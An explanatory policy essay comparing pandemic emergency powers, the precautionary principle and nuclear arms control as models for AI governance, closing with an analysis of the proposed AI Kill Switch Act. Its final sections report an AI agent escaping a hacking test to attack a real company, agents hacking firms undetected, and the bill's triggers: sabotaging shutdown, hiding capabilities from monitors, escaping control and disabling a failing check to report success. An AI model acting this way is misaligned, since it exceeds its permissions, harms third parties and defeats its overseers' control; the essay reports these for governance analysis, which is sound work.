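# Pandemic Measures, the Montreal Protocol and Nuclear Arms Control as Models for Governing AI

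## What these models are and what it means to apply them to AI

Governments sometimes restrict a dangerous activity before anyone can prove how much harm it will do. In 2020 they closed schools, workplaces and borders against a virus whose death rate epidemiologists were still estimating. In 1987 they agreed to cut production of chemicals that thin the ozone layer, while scientists were still working out how the thinning happened. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear missiles that neither had fired at the other.

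In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Proposals to model AI governance on existing institutions soon followed. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) recounts that UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, suggested a counterpart to the commission that regulates American nuclear plants.

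The precedents rest on emergency orders, moratoriums and treaty regimes. A single government can issue an emergency order overnight, using an emergency power, which is temporary legal authority to act faster or more intrusively than ordinary law allows. A trigger (an event, measurement or finding) activates the power, and a sunset clause ends it on a set date unless the authorities renew it. A moratorium is a temporary halt to an activity. A legislature can impose one, or the people doing the work can agree on one among themselves, as molecular biologists did in 1974 for certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. A voluntary moratorium needs no statute, but any participant can leave it. A treaty regime is a treaty together with the bodies, procedures and later decisions that keep it working. It usually takes years to build and can last for decades. Where the parties distrust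 each other, it also needs verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether they keep the agreement.

### How developers build frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Such a model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through a training run rather than by hand. They feed the model text, code and images, have it predict missing or following pieces, measure the error, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. They repeat this for weeks or months. Further training then rewards the model for useful answers and completed tasks.

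All this needs an industrial plant. The chips are specialised, and only a handful of companies can design or manufacture the best of them. The data centres hold tens of thousands of chips or more and can draw as much electricity as a city. Engineers count the calculation, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb puts the main stage of training at six operations per weight per token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A model with 500 billion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would then need

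6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Draft treaties on AI use figures of this kind as compute thresholds, quantities of training compute above which a rule applies.

Training an AI model produces a file containing the model's weights. A company can keep the file on guarded servers and sell access to the model, or publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify. Nobody can recall the file once it is published. A regulator can therefore inspect a large computing facility before and during training, but has much less to inspect afterwards. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) warn that AI is only code and that anyone with enough computing power can run it. That is true of a model whose weights are already in circulation, but training a new frontier model still requires a large computing facility.

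*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts the possible harms by cause. Misuse occurs when people use a model to cause harm, such as by designing a pathogen or attacking a power grid. Misalignment occurs when systems pursue goals their developers never intended. Systemic harms, such as mass unemployment, result from many separate decisions, with no single party to blame. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. The emergency powers and treaties proposed for AI mainly address the most severe risks from misuse and misalignment. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human input, is a particular worry because it could leave people very little time to react.

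Experts disagree about whether the gravest of these harms can happen at all. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war, though most did not say so. *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) reports that others see little hard evidence of existential danger and worry more about AI malfunctioning in national infrastructure. Scientists accept that many other hazards are real and argue only about how likely they are. People turn to the precautionary principle when scientists dispute whether the danger exists, as they do with AI.

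### The precautionary principle and the dispute over it

The precautionary principle is the rule that a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to delay action against serious harm. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a lack of full certainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". This wording is mild because it does not require any particular measure, and a government that finds every measure too expensive can say that it has complied.

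The weak form of the precautionary principle lets a government act before harm is proved, while the strong form requires the developer to show safety first. Scientists, officials and activists who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, in 1998 took the strong form, declaring that the proponent of an activity "should bear the burden of proof". Applied to AI, the weak form would let a government cap training runs before anyone had proved that a large model could escape human control, and the strong form would forbid a run until the company had proved that its model could not escape.

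The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the weak form as a truism but rejects the strong form because it gives no guidance. Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing and regulating hard, so a rule against creating risk forbids them all. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but delays good ones for patients who need them now. A ban on nuclear power pushes a country towards coal, which also harms health and the climate. Sunstein argues that people who find clear guidance in the strong form are considering only some of the risks.

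Sachs defends the strong form in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, arguing that it shifts the burden of proof but does not require the end of all risk. Firms would have to research the dangers of their products before harm occurs, and regulators could still weigh trade-offs. This reading avoids paralysis, but the principle's effect then depends on the standard of proof. Frontier AI development would probably stop if developers had to show "no appreciable risk", since nobody knows how to show that, but very little might stop if passing a set of safety tests were enough.

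Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, instead reserves special precautions for irreversible harms and catastrophic ones. The argument about irreversible harm borrows from finance, where an investor pays for an option in order to be free to act later. A regulator who cannot yet tell how large or likely a permanent loss is should likewise pay something now to keep the power to prevent it. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, calls this approach "act, then learn", as opposed to "wait and learn". It clearly fits the publication of a possibly dangerous model's weights, because a government that forbids publication this year can allow it next year but cannot undo it once it has happened. It fits a halt to training less clearly, because delay may lead to deaths and lost discoveries that later permission cannot reverse. Sunstein also grants that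 every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction.

Catastrophic risks are difficult to regulate when their probabilities are unknown. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that regulators should sometimes follow the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. For example, if option A leads to either getting $100 or being shot, and option B to either getting $50 or a slap on the wrist, B looks wise when the odds are unknown. Gardiner attached three conditions, which he took from John Rawls: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about the gains he gives up, and the rejected option includes an outcome that hardly anyone could accept. The threat must also be realistic.

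Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, finds that the condition about gains seldom holds where policy is in dispute. Eliminating the worst cases from AI, he writes, would also forfeit extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Maximin can also give silly answers, such as banning a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits when the worst case is a net loss of $10 million and a ban costs nothing. He replaces it with two questions that a regulator can often answer without probabilities: how much worse is the worst case than the other bad outcomes, and how much must be given up to avoid it? He concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable where the possible catastrophe is genuine and waiting to learn would be imprudent, for AI as for pandemics and climate change. A reply to Gardiner, *There is no core to precaution*, denies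 that any one decision rule can capture precaution. That may be right as philosophy, but a legislature still has to put something into law, and Sunstein's questions offer at least some guidance. They favour narrow, reversible measures over open-ended bans, because narrow measures give up less of the gain.

Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution has become a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it already obliges states to regulate AI against the risk of extinction. Judges have been more cautious. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as general or customary law, and in 2011 a chamber of the law-of-the-sea tribunal identified only a trend in that direction. Governments that want to restrain AI can cite the principle, but it is unlikely to compel those that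 don't.

### What can transfer from one field to another

Applying an older model to AI can mean three things. The most ambitious is copying an institution, as in the calls for an IAEA for AI. The second is borrowing one mechanism, such as control over a scarce physical input, with advanced chips in place of enriched uranium. The third is learning from a failure. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, failed partly because Moscow saw it as a way to cement American dominance, and drafters of an AI treaty can learn from that without adopting any of the plan. An argument against copying an institution may not apply to the other two uses.

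The fullest survey of such borrowing is Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). She searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language works that are mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear history, then checked their reference lists for more. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations. She sorted the remaining 43 into four problem areas.

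Some of these works study the early years of a transformative technology. Toby Ord, for example, found that Soviet spies had defeated the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, and concluded that AI developers cannot count on secrecy to buy time for late safety work. A second group deals with international security and borrows ideas such as deterrence, though most of these scholars reject the label "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI has so many civilian uses. Works on international institutions and agreements discuss the IAEA more than any other nuclear body, and criticise it a good deal. Their main concern is verification, though Mauricio Baker thinks the problem is manageable if inspectors concentrate on chips. The remaining works cover domestic safety rules. The nuclear industry provides a working example of the strong form of precaution, since operators must demonstrate that certain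 risks stay below a set level, which, as Sachs points out, is above zero.

Hatz's central finding is that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. Writers on AI can take a vocabulary for strategic rivalry from nuclear history, and learn to avoid approaches that failed or that worked only because of some feature AI lacks. The history also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because statesmen in the 1940s seriously considered handing atomic energy to an international body.

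The finding should be discounted somewhat because Hatz selected works that set out to draw nuclear lessons, so writers who think the comparison worthless were unlikely to be included. The 43 works show that the analogy is productive, but they do not establish that its lessons are correct, and some of the reviewed authors admit that there has been only one nuclear age to learn from.

Critics outside the sample object bluntly to the nuclear analogy. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and that policy built on the analogy inflates hopes of controlling the spread of models. An article from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that negotiators can count and cap. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance*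 argues that arms control has relied on visible tests, quantities or use, which human-level AI is unlikely to offer. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, warns that the analogy's picture of sudden destruction risks reviving the all-or-nothing thinking of the nuclear arms race. McNamara, who weighs both sides and favours selective borrowing, adds that governments own and guard nuclear weapons, while private firms lead in AI.

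These objections weaken the case for copying an institution more than the case for borrowing a mechanism. The National Institute for Public Policy article partly explains why, since it describes the AI rivalry as a competition over inputs, and chips are inputs that inspectors can count. Hatz notes two limits to the comparison with uranium: chips give off no radiation for a detector to find, and once someone releases a model's weights, controls on the hardware that trained it may no longer help. Much of the criticism doesn't apply to the ozone treaty, because the treaty dealt with commercial chemicals that private companies made for everyday uses.

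### Speed, parties and verifiability

The differences between AI and nuclear technology that come up repeatedly in Hatz suggest three tests for any of the older models, including those unrelated to weapons.

Speed is whether a measure can take effect before the activity it governs has advanced beyond what it covers. An emergency order takes hours or days, a training run weeks or months, and a treaty usually years.

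The test of parties covers how many states and companies have to agree, whether they want to, and whether they see the same danger. Hiroshima made clear what an atomic bomb could do, but there is no comparable agreement about the dangers of AI.

Verifiability is whether an outsider could detect cheating without intruding more than the inspected side will accept. Software is hard to verify, and data centres are rather easier.

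Passing one test can make it harder to pass another. A pandemic order is fast because only one government has to sign it, but for the same reason it applies only in that government's territory.

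## Emergency restrictions in pandemics

A government can impose pandemic restrictions on its own, but it often depends on another country to warn it of an outbreak. Countries share these warnings under the International Health Regulations, a treaty they rewrote in 2005 and have amended since. The treaty specifies who must report an outbreak and who may declare an international emergency. National law still governs the closure of schools, businesses and borders.

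### From an outbreak to a national order

When a health ministry learns of an outbreak, its officials assess whether it has a serious effect on health, is unusual, could spread abroad, and could lead to limits on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, within 24 hours of finishing the assessment. A ministry that assesses slowly can therefore still notify on time.

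WHO also hears of outbreaks from journalists and doctors. Under the amended Regulations in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024), WHO must ask the state concerned about such reports, and the state has 24 hours to give a first reply. This process, termed "verification" in the Regulations, is much weaker than verification under an arms treaty because the state under suspicion supplies the evidence. WHO can offer to send experts. If the state declines, WHO can tell other governments what it knows, but it has no right to inspect.

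WHO's Director-General then decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern", which means an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. He consults the government concerned, but can go ahead if they fail to agree within 48 hours. A committee of outside experts advises him, but he doesn't have to follow its advice. In July 2022 he declared an emergency over mpox although most of the committee's members opposed it.

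After a declaration, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers, tracing contacts or quarantining people who may carry the disease. Under the Regulations, these are "non-binding advice". They lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them, and they can't run past the second annual meeting of WHO's member states after the declaration.

Only national governments can turn the advice into law. *Emergency Law Responses and the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Houlihan and Underwood, 2021) describes two main routes. A government can declare a state of emergency under the constitution, as Spain and Czechia did, or use powers delegated by ordinary statute, as Ireland did. About 90 per cent of constitutions provide for emergencies, but only a handful mention disease. A 2020 survey of 106 countries found that slightly more than half relied on statutes,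 often public health acts. The statutory route has the advantage that courts and parliament keep their normal powers.

Officials in Wuhan announced a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases, later attributed to COVID-19, on 31 December 2019, and WHO picked up the announcement the same day. The expert committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree on whether to declare an international emergency. China sealed off Wuhan on 23 January, and the Director-General declared the emergency on 30 January, thirty days after the first report. Italy began the first nationwide lockdown on 10 March, followed by Spain on 14 March, France on 17 March and the United Kingdom on 23 March.

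The first national lockdown came 40 days after the declaration, and the British one came after 53. The declaration did not require governments to restrict anything, and most European governments waited until the virus was spreading widely in their own countries.

### What a week of delay costs

If infections double every *d* days, then over *t* days they multiply by 2^(t/d). With a doubling time of three days, a week's wait multiplies them by

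2^(7/3) ≈ 5.

A town with 1,000 infected people has about 5,000 a week later and 25,000 a week after that. Each week that the town delays a restriction leaves it with roughly five times as many patients, even if the restriction is the same and people obey it equally well.

Waiting for deaths before imposing restrictions is worse, because deaths reflect how many people were catching the virus weeks earlier. Suppose that one infected person in a hundred dies, three weeks after catching the virus, and that infections double every three days. A country's first death then suggests that about 100 people caught the virus on a single day three weeks earlier. By the day of that death, daily infections have doubled seven times, to about 12,800, or 128 times as many.

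The real virus spread slightly more slowly than in this example. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London put the British doubling time in mid-March 2020 at between 3.7 and 4.2 days, which means a week's delay multiplied infections by 3.2 to 3.7. Ferguson also complained that the government's advisers lost time by wanting comparable estimates from several independent groups. On 11 February, his own group published its first estimate of the share of infected people who die, but the advisers' consensus statement gave one only after 1 March. At the mid-March rate of growth, infections would have doubled about five times in between. Ferguson had an interest in seeing his group's figures accepted sooner, but the harm from waiting for scientists to agree is what the precautionary principle is about.

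Britain asked people with a cough or fever to isolate on 12 March 2020, a week after the first death in England. By the next day it was clear that the country had several times more cases than officials had thought. On 16 March the government advised everyone to reduce contact with others, and on 23 March it ordered them to stay at home. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, published in November 2025, calls the response of the UK's four governments "too little, too late". According to the Inquiry, a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England up to 1 July 2020.

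Knock, Whittles and colleagues, including Ferguson, made the estimate in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (2021). They simulated the epidemic in England's seven health service regions, modelling age groups, hospitals and care homes separately. They adjusted the simulation until it reproduced the recorded deaths, hospital admissions, test results and blood surveys. When they reran it with the lockdown a week earlier, deaths in the first wave fell from 48,600 to 25,600 (uncertainty range 15,900 to 38,400), so locking down earlier could have saved between about 10,000 and 33,000 lives. With the lockdown a week later, deaths rose to 132,800.

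The Inquiry presented this figure too confidently. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, the British statistics watchdog, objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* to the claim that modelling had "established" it. The regulator had also learned from Ferguson that the simulation moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier along with the lockdown. The 23,000 is therefore an estimate for starting both sooner, and does not isolate the effect of imposing a lockdown instead of voluntary measures on 16 March. The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive but kept the finding, which he said rested on all the evidence and not on one model.

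Another simulation, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, also moved the voluntary and compulsory measures earlier together and found a larger effect. Starting a week earlier would have meant 74 per cent fewer confirmed cases by 1 June and 34,000 fewer deaths, and England could have left full lockdown after 35 days instead of 69. Starting two weeks earlier would have cut cases by 93 per cent. The doubling formula alone gives nearly the same percentages, since a 74 per cent cut divides cases by 3.8 and a 93 per cent cut divides them by about 14, which is roughly 3.8 squared. Both studies find that an earlier start would have saved many lives, but they assume that the measures caused the decline, which some researchers dispute.

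### What the restrictions achieved

Seth Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial College published the best-known early estimate of the restrictions' effect in June 2020, in a study of eleven European countries. They estimated infections from deaths, allowed transmission to change when governments introduced new measures, and compared the result with a modelled epidemic in which nobody changed their behaviour. They concluded that the measures had averted about three million deaths by early May, and that lockdowns accounted for most of the effect.

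The economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke reached a very different result in a later meta-analysis. They excluded simulations and pooled the results of studies that compared actual death rates between places with stricter and looser rules. They found that the average lockdown in spring 2020 reduced COVID-19 deaths by about 3 per cent compared with recommendations alone. An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) used this figure to dismiss the Inquiry's estimate as "simply not credible". It also cited a study in the journal *Health Economics*, which found that countries that locked down earlier did not have lower excess deaths.

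Much of the gap between three million lives and 3 per cent comes from the choice of baseline. Flaxman and colleagues compared restrictions with people carrying on as normal as the virus spread, which nobody would have done for long. Herby and colleagues compared orders with advice, so their baseline includes whatever people did voluntarily, out of fear or because officials asked them to. If a model lets transmission change only when policy changes, its estimate of the policy's effect will also include changes that people made themselves. Comparisons between countries have the opposite bias, because governments often imposed the strictest rules where the epidemic was worst, which makes strict rules look ineffective.

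The statistician Simon Wood has taken the argument about voluntary change furthest, arguing in *Biometrics* that infections were probably falling before each of England's three lockdowns began. When he and Ernst Wit reworked Imperial's model of the 2020 epidemic, they reached the same conclusion for the first two lockdowns. If he is right, the advice of 16 March and people's own caution had already started to bring infections down before the first lockdown.

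An epidemiologist writing in The Independent reports that a survey on 24 March, one day after the British order, found social contacts 75 per cent below their normal level. This fits well with Knock and colleagues' estimates of the reproduction number, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. They put it at 2.8 before the restrictions and 0.68 in mid-April. A 75 per cent cut from 2.8 would give 0.7. An epidemic shrinks when the number is below 1. But the survey compared 24 March with normal times, so it doesn't show how much of the fall in contacts came before the order.

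There is good evidence that large cuts in contact stopped the first wave, but much weaker evidence on how much legal compulsion added to advice. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry is closer to Wood on this than the public quarrel suggests. Its chair, Heather Hallett, wrote in the *Module 2 Report* that the Inquiry does not advocate national lockdowns, and that the milder restrictions of 16 March might have made one unnecessary if they had come sooner.

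Knock and colleagues note that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also brought the autumn measures forward, since fewer people would have been immune by then. Some of the deaths avoided in spring might only have been postponed. Before vaccines existed, the lasting benefit of restrictions depended on what governments did with the time they gained.

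### Legal limits and abuses

Human rights treaties allow governments to restrict many rights to protect public health, but never certain others, such as freedom from torture. A restriction must have a basis in law, be necessary, and be proportionate. It is necessary if no milder measure would work, and proportionate if its benefit justifies its burden. Closing a crowded nightclub during an outbreak of a respiratory virus is easily both necessary and proportionate, while closing an empty beach is probably unnecessary.

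Houlihan and Underwood found that most constitutions have a sunset clause for states of emergency, usually of two to six months. Many also require the legislature to approve the declaration soon after the government makes it (within 24 hours in Fiji and 30 days in Spain), so the government can act at once but needs the legislature's approval to continue. In South Africa, an absolute majority of the legislature can approve the first declaration, but each renewal requires three fifths.

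Courts can strike down individual measures. Kosovo's Constitutional Court rejected a decree restricting movement because only the legislature could impose such a limit. Some Brazilian courts instead ordered lockdowns, reasoning that President Bolsonaro was failing in his constitutional duty to protect health. Even democracies differed in how much their courts intervened. The Regulatory Review's *Emergency Powers in Pandemic Response* summarises a comparison by the law professors Duncan Fairgrieve and François Lichère. They found that French judges, who had fast procedures for urgent cases, struck down specific measures more readily than British judges, who tended to defer to ministers.

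These safeguards often failed when governments were in a hurry or had other aims. Joelle Grogan, in an article for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, writes that the British Parliament had four days to examine the Coronavirus Act and that Danish members had twelve hours to examine changes to their epidemics law. Hungary's parliament gave the government almost unlimited power to make law, which it used to take funding from local authorities. Critics saw this as an attack on opposition-run towns. Chile's government used emergency powers against civil unrest, and Estonia's attached unrelated items from its political programme to a package of emergency measures. Houlihan and Underwood report that Rwanda, Somalia and Sudan imposed restrictions without a clear legal basis.

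Grogan warns against treating a formal declaration of emergency as the sign of abuse, because a government that avoids one may instead stretch an old health act well beyond its purpose, with even less oversight. Houlihan and Underwood conclude that safeguards generally worked in democracies but were weak or missing in states where courts and parliaments already lacked independence. Even where safeguards worked, they often came late, and many legislative inquiries began only after the emergency ended.

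### The backlash in American states

In the United States most of the orders came from state governors, and many legislatures later took powers away from them. Schwab's *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* counts sixteen states, with about 43 per cent of the country's population, where power moved from the governor towards the legislature. In fifteen the legislature made the change, and in Michigan a court did so at the legislature's request. Some of the new laws end an emergency after a fixed period, as short as ten days, unless the legislature extends it. Others forbid particular measures, such as closing businesses or restricting religious gatherings. The Regulatory Review, which looks at public health powers more broadly, counts at least 26 states that limited them. Florida has banned vaccine mandates during health emergencies, and Ohio prevents health officials from requiring masks in an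 outbreak.

Schwab thinks the cuts went too far. His example is a Kentucky governor who declares an emergency after tornadoes. Under the new law, the governor's orders expire after thirty days unless the legislature extends them, and the part-time legislature may not be in session. If the declaration lapses, federal aid may stall. He adds that in some states, gerrymandered legislatures whose majorities did not reflect the statewide vote took power from governors elected by the whole state. Pennsylvania's legislature, unable to override its governor's vetoes, amended the state constitution instead, though the voters approved the change. Schwab, formerly Pennsylvania's general counsel, isn't a neutral observer of that dispute.

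The legislatures also had a case. COVID-19 lasted for years, and a power to act quickly is a poor reason to govern by decree long after there has been time to pass a law. A thirty-day limit is also not extreme by international standards. Spain's constitution sets the same limit, and most countries require the first approval sooner. The problem in Kentucky is that the limit is short and the legislature may not be in session. Schwab's own remedy would automatically call the legislature into session in an emergency and let lawmakers change a single order without ending the whole emergency.

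Bans on particular measures are harder to defend than time limits. If a legislature forbids mask rules after one virus, the ban will still apply to the next, which may be far deadlier or spread differently. The law professors Christine Coughlin and Ana Iltis, whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, warn against both unchecked executives and rigid legislative limits. They propose that experts from several fields agree on measurable criteria for starting and ending a health emergency. Britain's Inquiry similarly recommended time limits and regular reports to Parliament on how ministers use their powers.

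### The international rules since COVID-19

WHO's member states amended the Regulations in June 2024 and added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". It applies to a communicable disease that requires rapid international action and is, or is at high risk of, spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming their health systems and causing serious social or economic disruption. The "high risk" wording lets the Director-General act before the damage occurs. However, the new level adds few duties. WHO's recommendations remain advice, and its new task of helping states obtain vaccines and medicines also applies to lesser international emergencies. States also rejected a proposal for an earlier, lower alert.

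Later outbreaks make that refusal look unwise. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, reviewing the spread of mpox in 2026, concluded that a health emergency is "a sign of failure" and not the point at which control should begin. International Health Policies' *IHP news 905* (2026), which reports the panel's view, also mentions an Ebola emergency still under way that November.

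The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 and apply to 182 of the 196 parties, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*. The number is high partly because amendments bind every party that does not object within a set period. The United States and Italy rejected them in July 2025. A year earlier, the US State Department had praised the amendments for strengthening global health security while respecting national sovereignty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*. The United States left WHO in January 2026.

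The Pandemic Agreement is a separate treaty, which the WHO assembly adopted on 20 May 2025. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against, and eleven abstained, including Russia, Iran, Italy and Poland. The United States had already left the negotiations. The Agreement is not yet in force, and countries can't sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens.

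The annex is meant to settle a bargain in which countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data, and companies that use them would share the resulting products. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give WHO access to a target of 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce, at least half of it as a donation. Declaring a pandemic emergency, the new level of alarm, would then have a material consequence, which it largely lacks under the Regulations.

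Negotiators missed their first deadline, and in May 2026 the member states gave them another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes rival plans from African states and the European Union. Both include a laboratory network under WHO and binding contracts with users, but they differ on who should hold the samples and data, on what terms, and when a company's duty to share benefits should begin. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September the parties were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential. After another round in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave the target as May 2027, more than seven years after the first report from Wuhan.

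### The conditions that made restrictions workable

Pandemic restrictions depended on being able to measure the spread of the disease. Britain tested so few people in early March 2020 that officials badly underestimated the number of cases, but they soon corrected their estimates using hospital admissions and deaths. The reproduction number also gave everyone a common target, since the epidemic would shrink if the number was below 1 and grow if it was above 1. Proposals to copy pandemic powers for AI have no equally well-understood number to use as a trigger.

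Governments could also slow the virus before they understood it well. A respiratory virus spreads when people meet, so keeping them apart works without a vaccine or a cure. American cities tried this against influenza in 1918, and the epidemiologist in The Independent estimates that it cut transmission by 30 to 50 per cent at most. COVID-19 had a reproduction number of 2.8, so transmission had to fall by about 64 per cent before the epidemic would shrink. The restrictions used against it were wider and stricter than any before them.

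Finally, governments could lift the restrictions, although this did not restore lost schooling or failed businesses. According to the Inquiry, none of the UK's four governments had a strategy for leaving the first lockdown when they entered it. England eased most of its rules on 4 July 2020 despite advice that this was high-risk, and was back in lockdown on 5 November. The vaccines that arrived that December gave governments a natural point at which to end the restrictions. When the more infectious Delta variant appeared in 2021, the four governments delayed reopening until more people had been vaccinated.

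## Emergency shutdown powers proposed for AI

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent belonged to OpenAI and combined a GPT model with one the company had not yet released. OpenAI had been running it in an internal test that measures hacking ability by prompting models to attempt advanced attacks. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the agent broke out of the test environment and attacked a real company. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said it was adding stronger protections around its training and tests.

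On 23 July, within days of the announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The hack drew a lot of attention to the bill but probably did little to shape it. The draft is timestamped 13 July, so Lieu's staff had probably written most of it before the public knew about the hack, which may be why the bill does not fit the incident well.

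### The AI Kill Switch Act

As drafted, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems built with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It binds companies that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it.

The $100 million figure is a compute threshold expressed in money. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. One dollar then buys

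4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600 ÷ 2 = 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP,

and $100 million buys 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens, which needs 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would fall just under the line. If rental prices halved, the line would move up to 1.44 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and models that the law used to cover would escape it without being any safer. The bill partly deals with this by requiring the Department of Homeland Security to update the definitions every year.

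The Secretary of Homeland Security can issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from whoever is monitoring it.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
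- It escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the third kind requires anyone to have suffered harm. The Secretary could therefore act on a warning sign, as the precautionary principle recommends and as most European governments failed to do in early 2020. But the bill defines lost control very broadly. One of its examples is a system that alters "operational rules or safety restrictions" without permission. That arguably includes a coding agent that switches off a failing check so that it can report success, which nobody would call an emergency.

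The trigger is also too narrow, because it excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The July hack began in a structured test. The department could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agent left its test environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could answer that the bill does not put that condition on "other structured testing". Some exclusion is justified, because companies have to provoke bad behaviour in tests to find it, but the drafters could have limited it to behaviour that stays inside the test. It is also unclear whether the bill covers unreleased models, because it identifies companies by the systems they offer to others.

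The Secretary acts through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need anyone's consent. The order must be proportionate to the incident. It can require the company to suspend particular accounts, cut off all users, stop running the model or shut it down altogether. The list does not mention training, but the wording is loose enough that the Secretary might try to stop a training run as well. A company would probably challenge that in court.

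A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and its activity records, warn users and confirm that it has complied. The department then verifies compliance, by inspection if necessary, and reports to Congress. Defying an order can cost up to $20 million a day. The smallest company the bill covers takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it could not keep paying that for long. A company that takes in $100 million a day ($36.5 billion a year) could treat the fine as an expense. The Attorney General can also sue for an injunction, which is much harder to ignore.

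Review is slow compared with the order itself. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. It could file on the first day, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling.

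The bill also contains no sunset clause for the order, requires no vote to renew it, and lists no conditions that a company could meet to have it lifted. This is a serious omission by the standards of most constitutions and of the American states that curbed their governors after COVID-19, but it would be easy to fix.

The bill's reporting deadline is also too long for an emergency law. A company has 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it, whereas the International Health Regulations give a state 24 hours once it has assessed an outbreak. A company may take much longer than either deadline to become aware of an incident. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to AI agents that had been working to hack other companies, in some cases undetected for months.

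Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that in late November Lieu became chair of the House Democratic caucus and wanted the bill passed in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. A bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again.

### California's recommendations and the SAFE AI Act

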